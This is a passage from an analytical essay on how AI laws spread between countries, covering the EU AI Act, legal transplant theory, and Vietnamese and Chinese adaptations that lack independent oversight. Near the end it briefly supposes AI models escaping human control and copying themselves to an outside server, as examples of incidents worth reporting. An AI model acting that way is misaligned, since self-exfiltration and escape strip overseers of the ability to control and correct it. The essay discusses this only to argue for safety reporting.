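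Some countries could adapt existing institutions. Brazil's bill, for example, would have its data protection authority coordinate oversight (Jornal Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara*). A shortage of expertise also can't explain the choices of Japan or South Korea, which could staff a European-style regulator. Almada's other explanation, active resistance, fits them better. He expects companies to lobby against EU-style rules and some legislators to avoid them because they want local solutions.

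### Crum's alternative to the Brussels Effect

Crum argues that looking for a single rule-setter misses how governments deal with AI. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions that are unsure how to reach a shared goal watch each other's attempts and copy what seems to suit them. Their policies may converge if some prove effective, or remain different if their circumstances differ.

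His first reason for applying this to AI is that its dangers are much less certain than those the GDPR addressed. Legislators writing privacy rules could draw on long experience that nobody has with AI. He also doubts that AI companies need to offer the same product everywhere. A social network gains from having all its users on one platform, but a hospital or car maker can replace one AI model with another, and developers can adapt applications for each market. This argument is convincing for hiring software or medical devices, but less so for the most capable models, which few companies can afford to train.

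His second reason is that the Act's text leaves its direction open. It bans certain practices and requires some disclosures, but it mostly sets up procedures whose details must be worked out later by standards bodies, companies and officials. It also leaves most high-risk applications to national authorities but general-purpose models to Brussels, and either approach may turn out to matter more. Crum concludes that such a law is unlikely to become a standard for others.

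An open-ended law may be easier to copy, since a legislature can keep the outline and fill in the details itself. Crum thought other countries might well copy the Act's outright bans because they are among its few concrete rules. The bans appear in three of the six countries' texts, while risk classes, which are part of the outline, appear in five.

The selective copying in the table fits his theory, but governments that imitated the EU and changed whatever their industries disliked would also produce it. Experimentalism requires governments to watch results and adjust. South Korea's law provides for regular review against international standards, according to Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, and the Brazilian rapporteur travelled abroad to study other models. Neither country could learn much from how the EU's high-risk rules work in practice, because those rules don't yet apply.

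Crum was assessing what was likely in 2025, not testing what had happened. Evidence against his theory would include countries with very different economies copying long passages of the Act, even arbitrary details, and keeping them unchanged, or governments revising their laws without looking at results elsewhere. Under his theory, the EU should also borrow from others. The Code of Practice modestly supports this, since it adopted safety frameworks that companies and the Seoul summit had developed first. If the EU never changes a rule because another country's worked better, the exchange will look much more one-sided than Crum expects. If governments change course mainly because the US threatens their trade, coercion will explain more than learning does.

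### What has weakened the model since 2025

The United States has opposed European digital rules much more openly since President Trump returned to office. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement on AI that the EU's members and China supported at the Paris summit. Crum reports that American pressure, together with similar complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act that spring. The technical standards companies needed were also late, so it is hard to say how much of the eventual delay American pressure caused.

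In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties for stand-alone uses, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved back a year to August 2028. Transparency duties went ahead in August 2026, as 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* told Korean companies.

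The delay makes the Act less useful as a model. Governments will have no European results before 2028 to show whether the high-risk rules prevent harm or what they cost, and those worried about losing investment can now cite the EU's own hesitation. South Korea's duties on high-impact AI took effect on 22 January 2026 (Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026)), more than 22 months before the equivalent duties in the EU Act, the supposed model for Korea's law. If Seoul starts issuing fines in 2027, European regulators could learn from Korea.

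The United States also puts pressure on countries that might follow Europe. On 15 July 2026 the US Trade Representative announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry into Brazil's digital trade and payment services. Eight days later, 20 Republican members of the House asked for trade talks to cover a Brazilian competition bill aimed at large technology platforms. The US Chamber of Commerce said the bill was "repeating Europe's mistakes", according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026).

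Brazil's lower house passed the competition bill anyway on 3 December, by 311 votes to 160 (The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026)). The bill still needs Senate approval, but the vote makes it less likely that fear of Washington has held up the AI bill, which the Americans had criticised less prominently. Disputes at home over copyright and the scope of the rules are a more likely cause of the delay. Even if Brazil passes the AI bill early in 2027, most of it will not take effect until 730 days after publication. Both of the EU's postponed deadlines will have passed by then, so Brazilian regulators will have some European practice to study before they enforce their own version.

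## Can a government adopt an instrument without the politics behind it?

South Korea, which borrowed from the EU AI Act, is a democracy whose courts can overrule its ministries. Vietnam also took risk classes from Europe, and China uses several of the same tools as European regulators, but in both countries a single party leads the government, the legislature and the courts. Vietnam and China have the instruments without the political commitments behind them in Europe, which include fundamental rights and independent judges. Whether these are still the same instruments depends partly on what a legal rule is, which legal scholars have debated since the 1970s.

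### What moves when a rule moves

Watson (1993), in *Legal Transplants*, argued that rules move easily, even between societies with little in common. One of his early examples is a rule about an ox that gores another to death. The Laws of Eshnunna, written in Mesopotamia nearly 4,000 years ago, made the two owners split the price of the living animal and the carcass, and the Book of Exodus contains the same rule. He also traced the spread of Roman law to Scotland and English law to New Zealand. He wrote that borrowing "has been the principal way in which the law has developed" (quoted by the legal scholar Peukert).

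*Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) sets out an explanation of legal borrowing that centres on lawyers, who need authority for whatever they propose. A rule from a respected foreign system already has some authority, so lawyers would rather borrow than invent. The explanation also holds that law develops largely separately from politics and economics. On this view, a government can adopt a tool without its politics, because the tool never depended on them. Some cases in AI law fit this view. The 10^26 compute threshold outlasted the executive order it came from, and the American testing institute kept much of its technical work under a government that disliked its old name.

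Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, replied that only a rule's words move between countries. Its meaning comes from the history and habits of the lawyers who apply it and, he wrote, "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". A duty to report "serious incidents" would then mean something different in a country where a newspaper can ask the ministry what it did with the reports than in one where no newspaper would dare to ask.

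In *Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments* (2007), the French political scientists Pierre Lascoumes and Patrick Le Galès define a policy instrument as a technical and social device that organises the relation between a state and the people it addresses according to some idea of what that relation should be. Ordinary regulation is based on the idea of a state that guards the general interest. A duty to publish information is based on what they call an "audience democracy", in which people in power have to explain themselves to a watching public. They also hold that instruments have effects of their own, whatever the government's stated aim.

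California's requirement that developers publish AI safety frameworks relies on an unstated political assumption, that people are free to read a framework, find it inadequate and say so. If a legislature copied the requirement in a country where criticism is dangerous, developers would still publish frameworks, but readers would be unlikely to point out their flaws.

Watson and Legrand disagree less than it seems. Watson accepted that a borrowed rule would work differently in another country. He meant that texts, concepts and structures move, whereas Legrand meant that a rule isn't the same rule once people understand it differently. Teubner argues that Legrand can't easily explain why many institutions have moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries. He also argues that Watson pays too little attention to the pressures from outside the law that usually lead lawyers to look for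 a foreign rule.

Teubner based his answer on contract law. A 1993 European directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts brought the continental principle of good faith into British law. British judges had long resisted the principle, describing it in one 1992 ruling as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner disagreed with commentators who expected British law either to reject good faith or to absorb it. He called the foreign rule a "legal irritant", meaning that it forces changes in the law around it while lawyers rebuild the rule itself to suit local conditions. Because British and continental firms do business differently, he expected this attempt to unify European law to create a new difference, with British good faith ending up unlike the continental kind.

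His theory is the most useful of these for AI rules because researchers can use it to decide what to look for. They learn more by asking which official now handles the instrument, and what other laws that official can combine it with, than by checking whether the text survived, which is easy but not very informative.

### The transplant effect

The best-known statistical test of whether borrowed law works is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard. They rated 49 countries for "legality", an index combining scores for the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. They then separated countries that had developed their own law from those that had received it from abroad. They split the receiving countries into those that had adapted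 the foreign law or whose people already knew its basic principles, and those where neither was true.

How a country received its law predicted legality better than whether that law was English, French, German or Scandinavian. Countries that had neither adapted the law nor known it beforehand scored lower on legality and, through that, tended to be poorer. The researchers called this the transplant effect. Their explanation is that law works only if people want to use it and judges, lawyers and officials know how to develop it.

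The study concerns whole legal systems, many of which arrived by conquest, so it offers little evidence about a single reporting duty that a parliament chose for itself. Countries that were receptive to the imported law may also have done well for other reasons. Settlers in Australia and Canada already knew English law, but they also brought capital and kept close ties with Britain.

The index has a more basic limit on the question of politics, because it measures whether law is effective, mostly from the standpoint of someone with property or a contract to protect. Good reception helps an instrument work but doesn't determine whose interests it serves. A government could adapt a foreign AI law carefully to local conditions, have officials who understand it well, and use it very effectively to watch its critics.

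### Vietnam's version of the risk classes

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, less than three months after the National Assembly passed it and 33 other laws in a single day. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* finds substantial EU and OECD influence in the law, which has high, medium and low risk classes, bans manipulative uses of AI, and refers to transparency, accountability and human-centred technology.

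Under Vietnam's AI law, a provider decides which risk class its system belongs to and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology before deployment. The Prime Minister issues the list of high-risk systems and can amend it, and provincial governments propose changes based on what they see locally. The state may also excuse a company from some duties to help it innovate, and can give local businesses vouchers for computing power, shared data and Vietnamese language models. The law separates the company that builds a system from the one that sells it, whereas the EU Act calls both "providers". Vietnamese officials can therefore excuse a start-up that builds a system from some of the paperwork while the seller stays responsible for safety.

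MediaLaws warns that companies in Vietnam may choose too low a risk class for their systems, and contrasts this with the EU's outside assessments. But most European providers of high-risk systems also assess their own work. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) points out that a provider can even declare that its system is not high-risk without outside confirmation, although it must follow criteria in the EU's AI Act. Vietnam may therefore have taken self-classification from the EU, along with any weakness in it.

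The two laws differ more clearly in how they delegate power to the executive. Seventeen of the Vietnamese law's 35 articles leave details to the government, and the main decree followed in April 2026. The EU Act also lets the European Commission change the list of high-risk uses, but the Commission must apply the Act's criteria, the European Parliament or the member states can block the change, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it. In Vietnam, the executive alone sets and changes the list, and nobody outside it has the authority to correct the list if a company or citizen thinks it covers too much or too little.

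The vague prohibitions give officials more discretion. The law refers to "violating lawful rights and interests" and to severely harmful uses of AI without defining either, and officials could read both broadly alongside Vietnam's cybersecurity and national security laws. MediaLaws also notes that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and drafted the country's data protection law, oversees the creation of datasets under the AI law. MediaLaws' main concern is predictive policing and biometric systems, where the state is both regulator and user.

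This criticism is about the law's design, because nine months is too short to establish a record of how officials use it. Some of the flexibility also has an innocent explanation, since a country with few AI specialists may sensibly pass an outline and fill it in as it learns. The EU similarly left technical details to standards bodies.

MediaLaws gives two reasons for the borrowing. A formal law offers investors predictability in a region where Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand compete for the same money, and it supports Vietnam's credibility as a partner in its free trade agreement with the EU. European vocabulary serves both purposes, which helps explain why Vietnam adopted it without giving a court the power to strike down the Prime Minister's list, a power that would not directly serve either. Teubner's account fits the outcome well. Vietnamese law adopted the risk classes but changed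 them, and they are now part of a system in which the state supervises AI companies, funds them and sets their direction.

### China's filings and assessments

China has no general AI law. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required online services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment, and part of each filing becomes public. The same rules let users switch off personalised recommendations and require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns the orders. The protections for delivery workers came earlier than comparable European rules.

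The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the filing duty to chatbots and similar services that can influence opinion, and also require a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard describes how providers should test their models. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also keeps one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

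This procedure is an evaluation before release with a numerical pass mark, which none of the three American state laws has. It also guards against models that pass by refusing everything. But the dangers it tests for include discrimination, breaches of other people's rights, and violations of "core socialist values", a category that covers calls to overthrow the political system. An engineer in London testing whether a model will explain how to make anthrax can use much the same method as one in Beijing testing whether it will discuss the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square.

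China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has even more in common with the EU's GDPR. Both laws give people the right to see, correct and delete their data, require impact assessments for risky uses, restrict transfers abroad and limit purely automated decisions. China's maximum fine, 5 percent of annual turnover, is higher than the EU's 4 percent.

The two laws differ most when the state holds the data. EU law requires independent data protection authorities, which can investigate ministries as well as companies. In China, the internet regulator coordinates enforcement, and government bodies don't have to tell people they are collecting data if doing so would impede their work. When a government body breaks the law, the usual remedy is an order from its superiors to improve. Individuals can still sue a company that refuses their requests about their data. The Chinese law therefore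 gives citizens fairly good protection against companies, at least on paper, but very little against the state.

| Duty | What the company hands over | Who receives it | What the recipient may do | Who can overrule or expose the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI (main duties from December 2027) | Registration and, on request, technical documents | National authorities; the public sees most registrations | Order changes, fine the company or withdraw the system | Courts, parliaments, rights bodies and the press |
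| California, incident reports | Account of the incident | Office of Emergency Services | Pass it to other authorities and publish totals; the Attorney General may sue | Courts, the legislature and the press |
| Vietnam, classification notice | The system's risk class | Ministry of Science and Technology | Supervise under rules the government writes by decree | Mainly the executive itself |
| China, algorithm filing | Type, use and self-assessment of the algorithm | Internet regulator | Demand corrections, fine the company or suspend updates | Mainly higher state and party bodies |
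| China, generative AI assessment | Test results and information on training data and safeguards | Internet regulator | Refuse registration, which keeps the service off the market | Mainly higher state and party bodies |

What the company must measure or disclose is therefore the easiest of an instrument's three parts to copy. The recipient may have a similar name and website. The largest difference is in the checks listed in the last column. A legislature doesn't copy these when it copies an AI law, because in Europe and California they are in the constitution and other statutes.

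### How much protection was in the EU Act?

Almada and Radu doubt that the AI Act does much for rights even in Europe, whereas people who worry that copies of it will lose its commitment to rights usually assume that the original has one. If the Act spreads, Almada and Radu expect governments and companies to adopt a model that gives weak protection to the values the EU wants to promote, which they call a "side effect".

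The EU AI Act's weakness in protecting rights stems partly from the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the authority, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore relied mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, and modelled the Act on European product safety law. Regulators could then draw on decades of experience with dangerous products and on inspectors who already knew the system, but this approach also meant treating threats to people's rights like product faults.

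Product safety law handles faults by calculation:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Almada and Radu argue that the product safety approach is liable to neglect harms that build up from small acts or that can't sensibly be expressed as a number. Suppose, as an invented example, that a surgical robot injures one patient in 10,000 and that each injury does €500,000 of damage. The risk is €50 per operation, which the maker can compare with the cost of a better sensor. Then suppose that a city uses software to choose which welfare claimants to investigate for fraud. An investigation might cost a claimant €20 in lost time, so the risk per claimant looks tiny. But if the software picks the same few neighbourhoods every year, people there may be suffering discrimination that doesn't show up in the figure for any single investigation.

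Another concern is who interprets the law. Its requirements for high-risk systems are abstract, so companies have to turn them into software, often using technical standards written by private bodies whose meetings few outsiders attend. Engineers may therefore decide what a right to equal treatment requires in practice.

The side effect could reach other countries through companies or through legislatures. A company that meets the Act's technical standards worldwide may believe, and persuade its customers, that it has dealt with fundamental rights. A legislature that copies the Act may also copy its limits. Most legislatures don't need the Act's workaround, because they don't share the EU's constitutional problem and could regulate rights directly, but many lack the expertise to write their own rules for AI and so might copy it anyway. Almada and Radu think the side effect is less likely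 to spread through legislatures than through companies.

Their article appeared in February 2024, before the Act was final, and somewhat understates the result. The final Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. It also lets anyone complain to the authorities and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. These provisions have substance, but they depend on other European institutions. A complaint matters more if a court can make the authority deal with it, and an explanation of a refused loan is most useful to someone who can then sue under discrimination law.

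Much of the protection that Europeans associate with the AI Act comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, data protection law and the courts. A country can therefore copy the Act word for word and still not adopt those protections, because they aren't in the Act's text.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) accuses Anu Bradford of treating compliance with EU rules as agreement with EU values. Meta rebuilt its data systems for the GDPR because it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and faced fines such as the €1.2 billion one imposed in May 2023. Fear of fines is enough to explain the change. The criticism may be unfair to Bradford's theory, whose five conditions don't require a company to agree with anything, but the warning also applies to governments. Vietnam's use of European vocabulary shows that Vietnam found it useful,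 but doesn't show that it shares European values.

A country that wants the commitments could look to the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, starts from principles such as dignity, equality and privacy and applies them to AI of every risk level. But Almada and Radu report that the EU's negotiators had instructions to bring the draft closer to the AI Act, with its risk classes and technical standards. If they succeeded, the convention has some of the same weaknesses as the Act.

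### What an audit needs

Audits, incident reports and licences have different requirements, so some may be easier than others to separate from the political commitments behind them. An audit needs an auditor who can see the evidence and report unfavourable findings. When the developer is a private company, the auditor mostly needs to be independent of that company, which any kind of government can try to arrange.

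China has adopted audits of personal data handling without the politics behind them. Since May 2025, companies that handle the data of more than 10 million people have had to audit their compliance at least every two years, and the regulator can order a company to hire an outside auditor after a serious problem. An auditor may not examine the same company more than three times in a row, a safeguard also used in financial auditing. These audits don't require free elections, but the auditor needs skill, access and some assurance that an unfavourable report won't end its business.

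That assurance may fail if the developer has allies in government. An auditor who finds that a national champion ignored its own safety procedures needs protection from officials as well as from the client. If the system belongs to the police, the client is part of the state, so the auditor must be independent of the state to be independent of the client. Auditing a government's own AI therefore requires a political commitment, because the government has to accept an auditor it can't dismiss for findings it dislikes.

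Democracy does not guarantee good audits either. New York City had free newspapers and independent courts but lacked the staff or the will to properly enforce its law on hiring software.

For many poorer countries, limited administrative capacity is a more immediate obstacle than politics. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, summarise critics who warn that copied EU rules may not fit local economies, social norms or regulators' resources. One Nigerian bill would require risk assessments but doesn't sort risks into levels, and Okolo and Raji consider its technical requirements inadequate. A Kenyan bill would license people working in AI and robotics, but critics say its means of enforcement are weak. Both problems have little to do with the politics of the country the idea came from, and more trained inspectors would help with each.

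Okolo and Raji also describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which shares some language with the EU Act. It names environmental damage and threats to African values among its main risks, partly because foreign mining and oil companies have polluted the continent. The strategy is not binding, but it shows that a government can borrow an instrument and change the risks it covers.

### What a reporting duty needs

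The American duty to report incidents is narrower than the EU's and easier to separate from the politics behind it, because its definition of an incident mentions no rights. Any government could adopt that definition immediately. A country that copied the EU's category of fundamental rights breaches would have to specify which of its own laws it meant, and if those laws were weak, the category would cover very little.

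Reporting also depends on people believing that they will be better off disclosing a problem than staying silent. Aviation suggests that this doesn't require a democracy, since China set up a confidential reporting system for its pilots and controllers in the 2000s, as many other countries had done following NASA's example. Everyone involved wants to prevent crashes, and a report about a confusing runway sign doesn't threaten anyone powerful.

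Disease reporting in China is a less encouraging example. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built a technically advanced online system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. Yet when doctors in Wuhan saw an unfamiliar pneumonia in December 2019, local officials wanted to control what was reported to their superiors, and police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. China had ample administrative capacity, but the doctors lacked protection when their news embarrassed someone with power over them.

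Democratic governments also punish people who reveal embarrassing facts, so they differ from authoritarian ones in degree. A reporting duty requires a fairly specific promise that officials will not retaliate, even when a report reflects badly on them. A government can make that promise for one industry without making it for all of society, as aviation regulators have done. The promise is harder to keep after a large accident, which is the kind that AI laws such as California's are written for.

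Companies face a similar calculation. A developer may report an incident early if it expects a measured response, but it has every reason to call the incident a minor fault if it expects to lose its licence or have its founder detained. The power to withdraw a product strengthens a regulator, but it can also leave the regulator with less accurate information about incidents.

### What a licence needs

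Export licensing for chips depends on the licensing state being able to see where the chips go and cut off supply. It does not require a commitment to fundamental rights. Even in the United States, it came with little of the usual legal protection, because the export control statute exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, although courts can still hear claims that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has exceeded its powers.

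China has shown that a government can adopt a rival's legal instrument even when their political aims are directly opposed. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Licence applications for uses in the most advanced chips would be reviewed case by case. The design closely resembles the American rules on foreign-made chips, which by then were aimed mainly at China. Beijing suspended the measure the next month as part of a trade truce.

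China could not have copied the American position in the chip industry. It used rare earths because it dominates their supply, just as the Netherlands can license exports of lithography machines because ASML makes them. A country without such a product can pass an export licensing law, but the law will have little effect abroad. Malaysia can still regulate the data centres on its own territory. It could use licences to control who uses the chips there, but Washington would continue to decide how many chips Malaysia receives.

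A security alliance makes the American system work better because Dutch and Japanese controls close gaps that BIS could not close as easily alone. Such an alliance is a kind of political commitment, but it concerns rivals and shared threats, and governments with poor records on rights have joined similar ones.

A licence to train AI models inside a country would raise a different problem. Any government that controls its electricity grid and data centres could operate one. Without appeals or published criteria, officials could refuse a company permission because of what its chatbot says about the president. Courts and published reasons protect applicants, but the licensing system can work without them, so a government that doesn't want them loses little by leaving them out.

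### Can a stripped instrument do harm?

Critics say that adopting an instrument without the guarantees that accompanied it can be worse than having none, because it adds to the state's power. Borrowed laws have had this effect before. Britain put a ban on homosexual acts into the Indian Penal Code of 1860, other colonies adopted the same wording, and several kept it long after independence. In China, chatbot safety checks also test whether answers conform to the state's political line. Regardless of what it learns about accidents, a regulator that collects training data sources and lists of blocked words learns a good deal about how to control speech.

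An instrument adopted without the politics behind it can also improve a government's reputation. A ministry can point to its risk-based AI law in trade negotiations or at a summit, and foreign officials who recognise the vocabulary may ask no further questions. This is a form of decoupling aimed at an audience abroad. It works only as long as those officials look at the text of the law and not at who receives the information collected under it.

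Governments that disagree about rights may still want to avoid the same disasters. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. Five months later, the Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed a convention that obliges states to notify each other of nuclear accidents likely to spread radiation across borders. They did not have to settle the Cold War first, and the convention did not require them to change how they treated their own citizens.

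Something similar could happen with AI. A Chinese government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 covers systems that escape human control and the misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons, which also concern Western laboratories. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 presupposes some common interest, though its scope is unclear. Refusing to share methods of testing for these risks until China has independent courts would mean waiting a very long time, and a model that escaped control there in the meantime would also affect other countries.

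Both arguments hold, but for different kinds of information. A report that a model copied itself to an outside server helps prevent accidents and contains almost nothing about any citizen, while a register of what people ask chatbots about politics helps with surveillance but hardly at all with preventing accidents. Many duties can serve both safety and political control. Rules on harmful content, for example, can stop a model from helping someone build a bomb and from criticising a minister, and the same moderators may enforce both. The case for encouraging a government to adopt an instrument is strongest where the law limits it to physical dangers that engineers anywhere would recognise.

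Such limits last only if the government can't remove them at will. Vietnam's law leaves details to the executive in 17 articles, so a decree could turn a narrow duty into a broad one without a vote. A foreign agency that offers help with testing or incident reporting could ask for the law itself to define an incident, and could keep some influence by making the help ongoing. Free software such as Britain's Inspect offers no such influence, because a laboratory that has downloaded it can write whatever test questions it likes.
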